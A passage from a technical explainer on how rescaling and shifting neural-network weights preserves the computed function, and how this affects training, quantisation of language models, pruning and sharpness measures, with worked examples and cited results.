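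Experiments support this. Zhao and colleagues report that Kunin and co-authors saw imbalance decrease exponentially at large learning rates. Zhao and colleagues also cite a proof that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples, favours balanced solutions when the loss has a rescaling symmetry.

The softmax sums are more robust because every gradient step adds zero to them, so finite steps preserve them exactly, apart from rounding. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, also preserves them if it starts from zero. But momentum breaks the conservation law for rescaling, because past gradients satisfied the zero condition for past weights and generally don't satisfy it for the current ones.

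Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) studies a continuous version of Adam on two-layer linear networks. Its numerical tests found no conservation laws except when each layer has a single weight. The two weights, w and a, then move at the same speed, so their absolute values rise or fall together and |w| − |a| stays constant. Adam can also change the softmax sums, because it divides the gradients of different logits by different numbers.

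Nguyen and Montúfar tracked the attention quantities while training a language model by SGD with a constant step size. The quantities could stay approximately constant while the loss fell, but for some groups of parameters they drifted during long training. The conservation laws therefore describe plain gradient descent with small steps well, but they are a poor guide to most language models, because those are trained with Adam and weight decay.

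### Weight decay balances each unit

Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. The penalty differs between equivalent networks, so it removes the freedom to rescale. Let A be the size of a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias, and B that of its outgoing weights. After rescaling by λ, their share of the penalty is proportional to

λ²A² + B²/λ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives λ⁴ = B²/A², so the best factor satisfies λ² = B/A. Both terms then equal AB, and the total is 2AB. A unit with A = 8 and B = 0.5 shows how much this can save:

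| Factor λ | Incoming size | Outgoing size | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 64.25 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1/8 | 1 | 4 | 17 |

In a deep network, all units are balanced simultaneously at the minimum. *Synaptic balancing* (Stock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for recurrent networks with ReLU-like units. If training minimises a loss plus a penalty on a positive power of each recurrent weight's size, every local minimum is balanced, because a small rescaling of an unbalanced network would lower the penalty without changing the loss.

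Training approaches this balance gradually. Under gradient flow with a penalty of ½ω times the sum of squares, the difference that is conserved without a penalty shrinks in proportion to e^(−2ωt). With a learning rate of 0.1 and ω = 0.0005, it halves about every 6,900 steps, so a short training run can leave much of the initial imbalance in place. Stock, Harvey and colleagues trained recurrent ReLU networks with 256 units and found that the imbalance stayed fixed without a penalty but fell with one, to well below the level in networks whose weights they had shuffled.

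The penalty at balance, 2AB, still depends on the function, so weight decay also influences which function and which hidden representations the network learns.

Balance cannot set the size of weights that feed into batch normalisation, because no outgoing weights compensate for their scale. Here the loss does not change with the length of w, so the gradient g is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras's theorem, each step of gradient descent increases ‖w‖² by η²‖g‖². Weight decay shortens w, and the two effects cancel at

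‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2ω),

where G is the size of the gradient for weights of length 1, provided that ηω is small and G stays roughly constant. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold would double the length of the weights. The sizes of such weights can therefore reflect the training settings more than anything in the data.

### Why equivalent networks learn differently

Rescaling a ReLU unit by λ = 4 makes its incoming weights four times as large and their gradients a quarter as large. Relative to the weights' size, one step of gradient descent therefore changes the incoming weights one sixteenth as much as before, and the outgoing weights sixteen times as much. Since the incoming weights and bias set the position of the hinge, training mostly changes how strongly the function bends there and barely moves the hinge. *Path-conditioned training* notes that extreme rescalings of the initial weights can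 make training arbitrarily poor.

Ollivier traces the problem to how gradient descent measures distance. For a small learning rate, each step from θ goes approximately to the setting θ′ that minimises

loss(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2η).

The second term penalises changes in the parameters' numerical values, even though equal numerical changes can have very different effects on the function.

Shifts cause the same problem. In a 2015 experiment by Ollivier, a network with 50 inputs and 50 outputs learned to reproduce a binary string in which about 75 per cent of the digits were 1. Ollivier then swapped the zeros and ones and trained again. All weights started at zero, so both networks initially computed the same thing, but the one trained on the string with more ones learned faster, because a weight's gradient is zero when its input is 0. With 38 ones and a bias, the first step changes each output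 unit's weighted input in proportion to 39, compared with 13 after the swap. Coding the inputs as −1 and 1 removes the difference, but the activations of hidden units can still be off-centre.

In a second experiment, networks with layers of 100, 30, 10, 30 and 100 units were trained to compress and reconstruct 16 random 100-bit strings. Logistic and tanh networks can compute the same functions, as the conversion formulas in the section on shifting show, but after 10,000 passes through the data, plain gradient descent had an average loss of about 36 bits per string with logistic units and 25 with tanh units.

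The natural gradient, which Amari proposed in 1998, measures a step by how much it changes the network's output probabilities. Suppose we replace a weight w with u = 4w. To have the same effect on the network, a step must change u by four times as much as it would have changed w. Plain gradient descent changes u by only a quarter as much, because the gradient with respect to u is a quarter as large. Natural gradient descent also divides the gradient by the squared effect of the parameter on the output, which is one sixteenth as large for u, so its step is (1/4) ÷ (1/16) = 4 times as large.

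Its full matrix has one entry for every pair of parameters, which is too many for a large network. Ollivier developed versions that need less computation because they treat each unit separately. Given the same computing time, the two most accurate versions reached losses of 0.3 to 1.5 bits on the compression task. Two simpler versions, which kept only a few entries per unit, reached 1.5 to 3.5 bits. Those entries include the ones linking each weight to the bias, so that a change in the weight on an input with a nonzero average also adjusts the bias. Removing these linking entries from one method raised its loss to about 12 bits with logistic units, but only to about 3.5 with tanh units. This supports Ollivier's explanation, although the task was very small.

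Even the natural gradient is exactly invariant only for infinitely small steps. Zhao and colleagues describe numerical methods that reduce the error for finite steps. Steps along function-preserving directions don't change the output, so the matrix that must be inverted to compute the natural gradient has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, but this again makes the method depend on the parametrisation. Because of this dependence, logistic and tanh runs in Ollivier's tests began to differ after about a dozen steps, though they performed equally well overall.

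### Fixing weights and thresholds in advance

A simpler option is to allow only one scale for each unit. Qin and colleagues trained ReLU networks with incoming weight vectors of length 1 and thresholds within a bounded range. They fitted functions of one and two variables, such as sin(4πx) with 20 hidden units and 200 data points. In plots for several random starts, the restricted networks fitted better than unrestricted ones and depended less on the start. They trained the restricted and unrestricted networks with different Matlab routines, so the restrictions may not explain the whole improvement.

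For deeper networks, Qin and colleagues let the threshold range double with each layer. This follows from a bound on a single unit's output, but the next layer receives the outputs of many units. For example, if inputs have length at most 1, four first-layer units can each output 2. A weight vector with ½ for each unit has length 1 and gives a weighted sum of 4, but the range allows thresholds only up to 2. The restrictions may therefore exclude some functions of deep networks, although they provably exclude none when there is one hidden layer.

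### Training on path products

Path-SGD measures the size of a step using the products of weights along paths through the network. Rescaling leaves these products unchanged, so the method avoids choosing a scale. For a unit with one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight a, this means dividing the gradient with respect to w by a². The step in w becomes −ηδ/a, where η is the learning rate and δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product wa. Rescaling by λ multiplies w by λ and divides a by λ, so it also multiplies the step in w by λ.

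*Path-conditioned training* keeps ordinary gradient descent but rescales the network once, before training. Gradient descent on the weights also changes the path products, in directions that depend on the scales. The method, PathCond, chooses scales that make this change resemble gradient descent on the path products themselves. ResNet-18 has about 10⁵³ paths, too many to list, but PathCond needs only one number per parameter, and a single backward pass computes all of them. It then adjusts one unit's factor at a time, usually for fewer than ten rounds.

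On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, PathCond let fully connected networks reach 99 per cent training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer passes through the data. Equi-normalization, which rescales repeatedly during training to keep the weights small, gave no gain in this test. In a convolutional network, PathCond raised the best test accuracy from 77 to 80 per cent. Its rescaling took 22 to 103 per cent as long as one pass.

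PathCond's benefit was greatest at small learning rates and faded at larger ones, so part of it may come from larger effective steps. Theory and further tests suggest that PathCond helps most when layers differ widely in width or the initial weights are small. The experiments used SGD and did not include transformers.

### Moving along the fibre to speed up training

Teleportation moves the parameters to an equivalent setting during training, usually one with a larger gradient. *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries* (2025) explains why a larger gradient helps. If the gradient g changes by at most K times the distance moved, and the learning rate η is at most 1/K, one step lowers the loss by at least ½η‖g‖². A larger gradient raises this minimum decrease, at least for the next step.

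Rescaling can also increase K. Suppose a unit must learn the product aw = 4.1 and the loss is half the squared error. Moving from w = a = 2 to w = 8 and a = 0.5 keeps the product at 4 and multiplies the squared gradient by 64.25/8, or about 8. It also multiplies the steepest curvature by about 8, so the largest safe learning rate falls to about one eighth of what it was. The guaranteed decrease in loss at that learning rate is about the same as before. Rescaling a single unit therefore gains almost nothing, and rescaling without a limit would make the gradient arbitrarily large.

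With many parameters, teleportation can also improve the direction of the step. At a point where the gradient g is largest among all settings with the same loss, any small move that keeps the loss constant leaves the length of g unchanged to first order. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, must then map g to a multiple of itself. If H is invertible, H⁻¹g is also a multiple of g, so gradient descent moves along the same line as Newton's method, which uses curvature to choose its steps. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers for large models, notes that the multiple is unknown, so the step may still have the wrong length. The argument also does not apply if symmetries cannot reach every setting with the same loss, which may be the case.

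Until recently, teleportation had been tested only on a small scale. *Continual Optimization with Symmetry Teleportation for Multi-Task Learning* (2025) cites only three earlier works on teleportation, one of which developed a method for small networks, such as those with three layers. *Teleportation With Null Space Gradient Projection for Optimization Acceleration* (2025) extends the tests to larger image sets, electricity and traffic data, and a language dataset. It combines teleportation with momentum, Adagrad and Adam, whereas earlier studies mostly used plain SGD. It also notes a drawback of the older algorithm, which needs two matrix inversions per update. These broader tests support using teleportation to speed up training, but their scale is far below that of current language models.

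### Synaptic balancing in recurrent networks

Noise is another reason to prefer one equivalent network over another. If random disturbances of a fixed size affect every unit, rescaling changes how strongly the disturbances spread, even though it preserves the function the network computes without noise. Stock, Harvey and colleagues derived a rule that reduces this spread in recurrent networks, using only information available at each unit and its connections.

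Each connection has a cost, the square of its weight times the average squared slope of the sending unit's activation function. For a ReLU unit, this average is the fraction of time for which the unit is active. Each unit j computes gⱼ, the total cost of its incoming recurrent connections minus that of its outgoing ones. The weight W from unit k to unit j then changes at the rate

W·(gₖ − gⱼ).

When the regularisation penalty on a unit's incoming weights is too large, those weights shrink and its outgoing weights grow. These changes offset each other, so the weights are only rescaled and the network's function stays the same throughout.

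For example, two units that are always active might have a weight of 4 from the first to the second and a weight of 1 back. The penalties are 16 and 1, so g is −15 for the first unit and 15 for the second. The larger weight shrinks and the smaller one grows until both are 2. Their product stays at 4 throughout, and the total penalty falls from 17 to 8.

Stock, Harvey and colleagues prove that the rule converges exponentially fast to a unique balanced state if every unit can influence every other through some chain of connections. If a connection runs in one direction only, no balanced state exists, and the rule keeps shrinking that connection's weight towards zero while input or output weights grow to compensate.

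In simulations, the rule was applied to trained ReLU networks that had to accumulate one of two signals, depending on the context. As noise in the hidden units increased, the original networks' performance deteriorated faster than that of the balanced ones. Balancing cannot protect against noise in the input, because equivalent networks respond to any input in the same way. The rule resembles some observed changes in biological synapses, but the evidence that it makes networks more robust comes from theory and simulation.

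## Rescaling and shifting before quantisation

Quantisation rounds a network's numbers to a coarse grid, usually with 4 or 8 bits each instead of 16 or 32, which saves memory and allows faster arithmetic. Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in accuracy after this rounding, just as noise in their hidden units can affect them differently. Engineers therefore often rescale and shift a trained network before quantising it.

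### Two channels on one grid

A symmetric grid with b bits contains whole multiples of a step. The step is usually the largest absolute value on the grid divided by 2^(b−1) − 1 (127 for 8 bits and 7 for 4 bits). Rounding moves each value by at most half a step. Many values must share one step, because storing a separate step for each would take up the memory that quantisation saves. One large value therefore makes the grid coarser for all the others.

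Suppose a network has two ReLU units, or channels, without biases. Channel A has incoming weights (0.1, 0.03) and outgoing weight 10. Channel B has incoming weights (10, −6) and outgoing weight 0.1. If we define a channel's range as its largest absolute incoming weight, the range is 0.1 for A and 10 for B. On the input (1, 1), A outputs 0.13 and B outputs 4, so the network outputs 10 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.7.

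With one 8-bit grid per layer, each layer's step is 10/127, or about 0.079, so channel A's incoming weights can only round to −0.079, 0 or 0.079. If we multiply A's incoming weights by 10, divide its outgoing weight by 10, and do the opposite for B, the step falls to 0.0079.

| | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights of A | 0.1, 0.03 | 1, 0.3 |
| The same, rounded | 0.079, 0 | 1, 0.299 |
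| Incoming weights of B | 10, −6 | 1, −0.6 |
| The same, rounded | 10, −5.984 | 1, −0.598 |
| Outgoing weights of A and B | 10, 0.1 | 1, 1 |
| The same, rounded | 10, 0.079 | 1, 1 |
| Output at full precision | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Output after rounding | 1.10 | 1.70 |

### Cross-layer equalisation

*Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem in MobileNetV2, a small image-recognition network. Rounding the network to 8 bits with one grid per layer reduced its accuracy on the ImageNet photographs from 71.72 to 0.12 per cent, which is close to guessing. Using a separate grid for each output channel gave 70.65 per cent, but this adds computation and not all hardware supports it.

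Their alternative, cross-layer equalisation, rescales each channel so that its incoming and outgoing weights have the same range. If these ranges are r₁ and r₂, the method divides the channel's incoming weights and bias by

s = √(r₁r₂)/r₂ = √(r₁/r₂)

and multiplies its outgoing weights by s. Both ranges become √(r₁r₂). In the example, s is 0.1 for channel A and 10 for channel B. Nagel and colleagues derive the formula by dividing each channel's range by the range of its whole layer, multiplying the results for the two layers, and maximising the sum of these products over all channels.

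The example is unusually favourable, because A's outgoing weight is large and B's is small. If both outgoing weights were 1, equalisation would give A a range of 0.32 and B a range of 3.16 in both layers. The ratio between the channels would fall from 100 to 10 in the first layer but rise from 1 to 10 in the second. Rescaling cannot change a channel's product r₁r₂, so it can only divide the imbalance between the layers.

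In deeper networks, the method goes through pairs of adjacent layers repeatedly until the factors converge. Nagel and colleagues applied it only within residual blocks. They also replaced MobileNetV2's ReLU activation, which caps outputs at 6, with an ordinary ReLU, because each rescaled channel would otherwise need its own cap.

| MobileNetV2, each step added to the last | Accuracy at 32 bits | Accuracy at 8 bits |
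|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.72% | 0.12% |
| Ordinary ReLU | 71.70% | 0.11% |
| Cross-layer equalisation | 71.70% | 69.91% |
| Bias absorption | 71.57% | 70.92% |
| Bias correction | 71.57% | 71.19% |

Equalisation accounts for almost all of the recovery and leaves the 32-bit accuracy unchanged. The last step, bias correction, estimates the average error that rounding causes in each unit's weighted input and subtracts it from the bias. This step is not a reparametrisation. The whole procedure recovered much less accuracy on ResNet-18, which lost only half a percentage point at 8 bits without it.

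### Absorbing a large bias

Equalisation divides a channel's bias by s, so the bias grows if s is below 1. A large bias can widen the range of the activations, which must also be quantised. Nagel and colleagues therefore move a constant c from the bias into the next layer, using the earlier shift for always-active units. The shift is exact only for inputs where the unit's weighted input z is at least c, so that the unit stays active after the shift.

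The method needs no data to set c. In a network with batch normalisation, the offset β and gain γ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's weighted input z. The method sets c = max(0, β − 3γ). If z is normally distributed and c is positive, z exceeds c on 99.865 per cent of inputs.

For example, β = 5 and γ = 1 give c = 2. If the outgoing weight is 0.5, the next bias rises by 1.

| Weighted input z | Contribution before, 0.5·ReLU(z) | Contribution after, 0.5·ReLU(z − 2) + 1 |
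|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

At z = 1 the original unit is active but the shifted one is off, so the next layer receives 0.5 too much. Such errors are rare for one unit but more common across a whole layer. If 100 units are shifted in this way and the values they receive are independent, about one network input in eight turns off at least one of them.

In return, the shift makes the grid finer. Nagel and colleagues let the activation grid extend six standard deviations from the mean, but not below zero. In the example, the grid runs from 0 to 11 before the shift and from 0 to 9 after it. On MobileNetV2, bias absorption lowered accuracy by 0.13 percentage points at full precision and raised it by 1.01 points at 8 bits.

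### SmoothQuant and activation outliers

In large language models, activations are usually harder to quantise than weights. A few channels have activations many times larger than the rest, and these outliers determine the step size for every value quantised on the same grid. Removing the outliers would damage the model because they carry necessary information.

SmoothQuant, which Xiao and co-authors introduced in 2022, divides the activations in channel j by a factor sⱼ and multiplies the weights that receive them by sⱼ. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, gives the factor as

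sⱼ = (largest activation in channel j)^α / (largest weight on channel j)^(1−α),

with both sizes in absolute value and α = ½ by default. This default is the formula for cross-layer equalisation, with the range of the activations in place of the range of the incoming weights. No ReLU is necessary, because the gain of the preceding normalisation layer can absorb the division.

Suppose that an outlier channel has activations up to 64, an ordinary channel has activations up to 1, and the weights on both go up to 0.25. The factors are 16 for the outlier channel and 2 for the ordinary one. After rescaling, activations and weights both go up to 4 in the outlier channel and up to 0.5 in the ordinary one. At 8 bits, 0.5 is about 16 steps on a grid that reaches 4, which is often precise enough. At 4 bits, 0.5 is less than one step.

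### Outlier Suppression+ adds a shift

Scaling alone uses the grid poorly if a channel's outliers lie to one side of zero. In *Outlier Suppression+*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that one channel in the language model OPT-66B has activations between −97 and −58, and another has activations between 5.7 and 43. Each channel spans less than 40, but a single grid covering both must span 140.

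Their method replaces each activation X by X′ = (X − z)/s, with a separate z and s for each channel. The shift rule from earlier cancels this change by multiplying each weight in the next layer by its channel's s and adding the old weight times z to the bias. Unlike bias absorption, this is exact for every input, because no activation function sits between the shift and the weights that cancel it. Usually, the preceding normalisation layer produces X′ directly, with gain γ/s and offset (β − z)/s. BERT, an older language model, also sends the normalised vector into a shortcut, so it needs an extra multiplication and addition there.

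The shift z is the midpoint between a channel's smallest and largest activation on a calibration sample. The scale s depends on a threshold t that all channels share. If a channel still extends beyond t after the shift, s shrinks it to fit between −t and t. Otherwise, s is 1. With t = 5, the two OPT-66B channels change as follows.

| | First channel | Second channel | Span of the grid | Step at 8 bits |
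|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −97 to −58 | 5.7 to 43 | 140 | 0.55 |
| Shifted | −19.5 to 19.5 | −18.7 to 18.7 | 39 | 0.15 |
| Shifted and scaled | −5 to 5 | −5 to 5 | 10 | 0.04 |

A smaller t allows finer quantisation of the activations but makes the weights larger. Wei and colleagues try a series of values and keep the one that least changes the layer's output when both weights and activations are quantised. Learning a separate scale for each channel instead was unstable and failed on OPT-66B.

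They then removed the shift, and after that the scaling too. Each question in the first two tests below has two possible answers, so guessing gets about 50 per cent right.

| Accuracy (%) | Full precision | Shift and scale | Scale only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B at 6 bits, PIQA (everyday physics) | 78.7 | 77.5 | 76.5 | 54.7 |
| OPT-66B at 6 bits, WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 68.9 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 49.4 |
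| BERT at 4 bits, SST-2 (sentiment) | 93.4 | 91.4 | 89.3 | 82.3 |
| BERT at 4 bits, MNLI (inference) | 84.9 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 63.7 |

Scaling provides most of the improvement, and the shift adds between 1 and 2.9 percentage points. The shift was not tested alone, so the table does not show how much it would achieve without scaling.

At 8 bits, Outlier Suppression+ and SmoothQuant performed almost equally with OPT-175B, scoring 79.6 and 79.7 per cent on PIQA, but at 6 bits they scored 80.0 and 52.6 per cent. Wei and colleagues also measured rounding errors for different choices of scale. SmoothQuant's scales gave the smallest error in the activations, and an older method's scales gave the smallest error in the weights. The Outlier Suppression+ scales gave the smallest error in neither, but they changed the layer's output least, with a mean squared error of 1,335, compared with 3,536 for SmoothQuant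 and 18,062 without scaling.

### From learned scales to rotations

At 4 bits, these methods still lose a lot of accuracy. On LLaMA-1-7B, with a separate activation grid for each token, Outlier Suppression+ had a perplexity of 14.17 and SmoothQuant 16.87, compared with 5.68 at full precision. OmniQuant trains the scales and shifts, one block at a time, to reduce the error in the block's output. It also trains limits for clipping large weights, and this clipping changes the function.

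Scaling can only move range between the activations and the weights of the same channel. A rotation can spread an outlier over many channels. For any rotation matrix R, multiplying both the activations and the rows of the weight matrix by R preserves all their dot products. Gordon, Dikstein and colleagues (2026), in *LATMiX*, give an example in which a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size, turns

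(10, 1, 0.5, 0.5) into (6, 4.5, 5, 4.5).

Both vectors have the same length. Rounding each to a 4-bit grid, with one step size for all four numbers, gives a total squared error of 0.68 for the first and 0.11 for the second.

QuaRot uses fixed rotations of this kind, and SpinQuant learns some of them. Both use one rotation for the whole residual stream. *ReSpinQuant* (2026) explains that this rotation folds into the weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs. A rotation inside a gated layer cannot be folded into the weights before it because of the SiLU. In *GaugeQuant*'s tests, running such a rotation separately took 3 to 5 per cent of the layer's time.

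Jokar collected results for Llama-2-7B with 4-bit weights and activations from the FlatQuant paper. FlatQuant learns a more general invertible matrix. GPTQ is a rounding method that adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for earlier rounding errors. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 at full precision.

| Method | Change before rounding | Perplexity, plain rounding | Perplexity, GPTQ |
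|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | Scales | 83.12 | – |
| QuaRot | Fixed rotations | 8.56 | 6.10 |
| SpinQuant | Learned rotations | – | 5.96 |
| FlatQuant | Learned invertible matrices | 5.79 | 5.78 |

OmniQuant's perplexity in the same comparison was 14.74. The gap between scaling and rotation is too large to be due to differences in tuning, but FlatQuant's small lead was reported by its own developers and is not all due to reparametrisation. On Llama-3-8B with plain rounding, FlatQuant's matrices reduced the perplexity from 1,267 to 8.50, adding scales reduced it to 7.95, and learned clipping then reduced it to 6.98.

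*GaugeQuant* compares equivalent networks more directly. It trained Llama-2-7B briefly with and without learning rotations, and the rotations did not influence the other weights. Both versions had a perplexity of 4.08 at full precision. With 4-bit weights, perplexity was 13.22 without the rotations and 5.45 with them. These figures come from a single passage of 2,048 tokens. When the activations were also 4-bit, the rotated version had the lower perplexity but answered slightly fewer test questions correctly, 59.4 per cent compared with 60.9.

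Scaling remains useful alongside rotation. *SmoothRot* (2025) notes that rotation alone can increase the error at 4 bits when outliers are extremely large, so it scales first to move part of each outlier into the weights. *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Quantization Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) compared combinations of the two under the same conditions and found that optimised rotations with optimised scales performed best. This optimisation often takes too much compute for large models, and the remaining option is to combine random rotations with scales computed from calibration data.

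### The best choice depends on the grid

These comparisons mostly use evenly spaced grids. Newer chips support 4-bit floating-point formats, whose grid points lie closer together near zero. In these formats each block of numbers has its own scale, with 32 numbers per block in MXFP4 and 16 in NVFP4. Jokar reports the following average accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scores 78.9 per cent before quantisation.

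| Change before rounding | NVFP4 | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| SmoothQuant | 75.7% | 70.3% |
| Rotation across all channels (QuaRot) | 74.1% | 62.9% |
| Rotation within each block | 74.1% | 70.5% |

The rotation that rescued Llama-2-7B is worse than no change in MXFP4. Jokar traces this reversal to a single source, but Gordon and colleagues' results support it. With plain rounding in MXFP4, QuaRot reduced accuracy on all eight models they tested. With GPTQ, it raised accuracy on five and lowered it on three.

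The vector (10, 1, 0.5, 0.5) illustrates a possible reason. If each pair of numbers has its own scale, the original outlier affects only the first pair. The rotation raises the largest value in the second pair from 0.5 to 5, so that pair needs a much coarser grid. Jokar still considers the size of the drop in MXFP4 unexplained.

Which of several equivalent networks performs best after rounding depends on the number format. A network's good performance after rounding is therefore no evidence that its weights describe the function better than the others' weights do.

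### Shifts after rotation

A rotation can spread outliers but cannot move the average activation vector to zero. Jokar cites the BASE-Q paper's finding that, after rotation, differences between the channels' averages caused up to 85 per cent of a layer's rounding error in Qwen2.5-3B. BASE-Q therefore learns a shift for each channel. *Quant.npu* (2026) also found averages far from zero in one type of activation before rotation, especially in Qwen models.

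Gordon and colleagues tested learned rotations with and without a learned shift, using MXFP4.

| Perplexity | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation across all channels | 13.35 | 17.70 |
| The same with a shift | 11.99 | 17.28 |
| Rotation within each block | 13.89 | 18.20 |
| The same with a shift | 14.43 | 24.04 |

A shift of zero was always possible, so the increases in the last row must come from how the method learned the shifts.

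### Changes that only nearly preserve the function

Gordon and colleagues' full method applies a shift and a general invertible matrix to the residual stream. RMSNorm cancels neither, so the transformed network is not exactly equivalent to the original, and the method trains it to stay close. In Qwen3-8B, this kept the full-precision perplexity between 10.236 and 10.248, compared with 10.246 originally.

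Other methods also depart from exact equivalence. According to *FPTQuant* (2025), OSTQuant scales queries and keys in a way that does not commute with rotary position encoding, so the two scalings do not cancel. The same paper describes FlatQuant as exact in theory but vulnerable to rounding errors when it inverts matrices. In *MorphoQuant*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) move the part of an outlier that the grid cuts off into what they call a bias. This term differs for every input, so it is an additional computation rather than a shift of a threshold.

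### What released models use

Many released 4-bit models use none of these changes. Jokar found none in the 4-bit weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Both developers keep sensitive parts, such as attention, at higher precision, and Kimi K2 Thinking was also trained with simulated rounding. But Qwen3-32B-AWQ uses scales that depend on the activations, and a DeepSeek model rotates one set of 4-bit activations.

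Meta released two quantised versions of the same model. For one, it learned rotations and then rounded the weights with GPTQ. For the other, it used no rotation and continued training with the rounding in place, which lets the weights adapt to the grid.

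## Importance scores that depend on the chosen weights

Rescaling a network before quantisation changes the sizes of its weights, and many methods use those sizes to judge which parts of a network matter. Pruning, for example, shrinks a network by removing units or connections, and the simplest version removes those with the smallest weights. Take a network with two hidden units, A and B:

y = 0.2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) + 4·ReLU(0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂).

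A's incoming weights have length 5 and B's have length 1, so pruning by incoming weight size removes B. If we rescale B by 10, the network becomes

y = 0.2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) + 0.4·ReLU(6x₁ − 8x₂).

B's incoming weights now have length 10, so pruning removes A instead of B. On the input (1, 0), both versions of the full network output 3, but removing B reduces the output to 0.6 and removing A reduces it to 2.4.

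Summing all of a unit's squared weights, including the outgoing ones, reverses the ranking in the same way. A's total is 25.04 in both versions, while B's rises from 17 to 100.16. The slope change at a unit's hinge is the product of its incoming length and outgoing weight, and it is 1 for A and 4 for B in both versions. Ranking by size agrees with ranking by this product if every unit is balanced. Long training with weight decay pushes units toward balance, so weight sizes are less arbitrary afterward.

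Classifiers that take a network's weights as input can also depend on the scale of those weights. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, fitted 480 small ReLU networks, each drawing a shape from one of six classes. They trained classifiers to identify the shape's class from the weights alone. A classifier that used summary statistics of the weights was correct for 96.7 per cent of the test networks. Its accuracy fell to 24.2 per cent after random reordering and rescaling by powers of two between 1/16 and 16, although the networks still drew the same shapes.

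The score of a classifier that ignores the order of the units fell from 96.7 to 20.0 per cent, so scale alone can cause such a large drop. When Cha and colleagues first rescaled each unit's incoming weights and bias to length 1, the classifier based on statistics scored 97.5 per cent on both versions.

Shifting thresholds caused a smaller problem in sine networks, where adding whole periods to a bias does not change the network's output. One published classifier takes as input the responses of hidden units in networks that encode photographs. Shifting the hidden biases by three periods changed 22.0 per cent of its predictions and lowered its accuracy from 57.8 to 54.4 per cent. A classifier that uses only the networks' outputs was unaffected.

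### Flat and sharp minima

Training usually ends near a minimum of the loss. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters move some distance away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s that networks at flat minima generalise better, meaning that their performance drops less from training data to new data.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used rescaling to show that common measures of flatness depend on the chosen weights as well as the function they compute. For example, let y = a·ReLU(wx) be a network with one hidden unit, with a single training example x = 1 whose correct output is 1, and let the loss be half the squared error. Every pair of positive weights with aw = 1 is a minimum and computes the same function. The largest curvature of the loss at such a minimum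 (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) is a² + w², which varies between these pairs.

| w | a | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

Dinh and colleagues proved that if a ReLU network with one hidden layer is at a minimum where the Hessian is not zero, equivalent networks can have arbitrarily large curvature.

Another measure of flatness is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss rises by less than some small amount. In the example, this region is a strip along the curve aw = 1. As w grows, the strip's width shrinks in proportion to 1/w, which is too slow for the total area to be finite. Dinh and colleagues proved that the volume is infinite for every minimum at which each layer has at least one nonzero weight. All such minima are equally flat by this measure, so it cannot explain why some generalise better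 than others.

These results show that a network can generalise well at a minimum that is sharp by these measures. They do not show that flatness and generalisation are unrelated among the networks that training normally produces, because training does not pick scale factors to make the curvature large. Rescaling can also flatten a minimum only so far. In the example, no equivalent network has a largest curvature below 2.

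*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) treats such constructions as special cases. It cites a 2019 study by Jiang and co-authors that compared more than 40 possible predictors of generalisation, in which measures of sharpness were among the best. It also notes that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks flat regions, improves generalisation on various tasks.

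### Sharpness measures that rescaling does not change

One remedy is to measure each parameter's movement as a fraction of its size. In the example, the largest curvature then becomes 2(aw)², which is 2 in every row of the table. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method introduced by Kwon and co-authors in 2021, is based on this idea.

Other proposals change what counts as a small movement in the parameters. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes a 2022 measure by Jang and co-authors that uses the Fisher information matrix, which is also used in natural gradient descent. It also cites a 2023 analysis which found that sharpness does not depend on the parametrisation if the distance measure is transformed together with the parameters. *The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) avoids the problem by measuring curvature with respect to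 the inputs instead of the weights.

A sharpness measure that is unaffected by rescaling can still change under a shift. The networks 2·ReLU(x + 5) + 1 and 2·ReLU(x) + 11, from the section on shifting, agree for all x between 0 and 4. Suppose the only training example is x = 2 with correct output 15, which both networks fit exactly. If we measure movements as fractions of each parameter's size and add up the curvatures, the sharpness is 313 for the first network and 153 for the second, so moving the bias into the next layer roughly halves it.

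Evidence on whether the invariant measures predict generalisation is mixed. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that researchers have used them to reaffirm the link between flatness and generalisation, but argues that sharpness also reflects the complexity of the learned function, so flatter is not always better. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) cites a 2023 study that found no strong correlation between the measures and generalisation across a range of modern architectures. It also cites a proof that some of the flattest models do not generalise.

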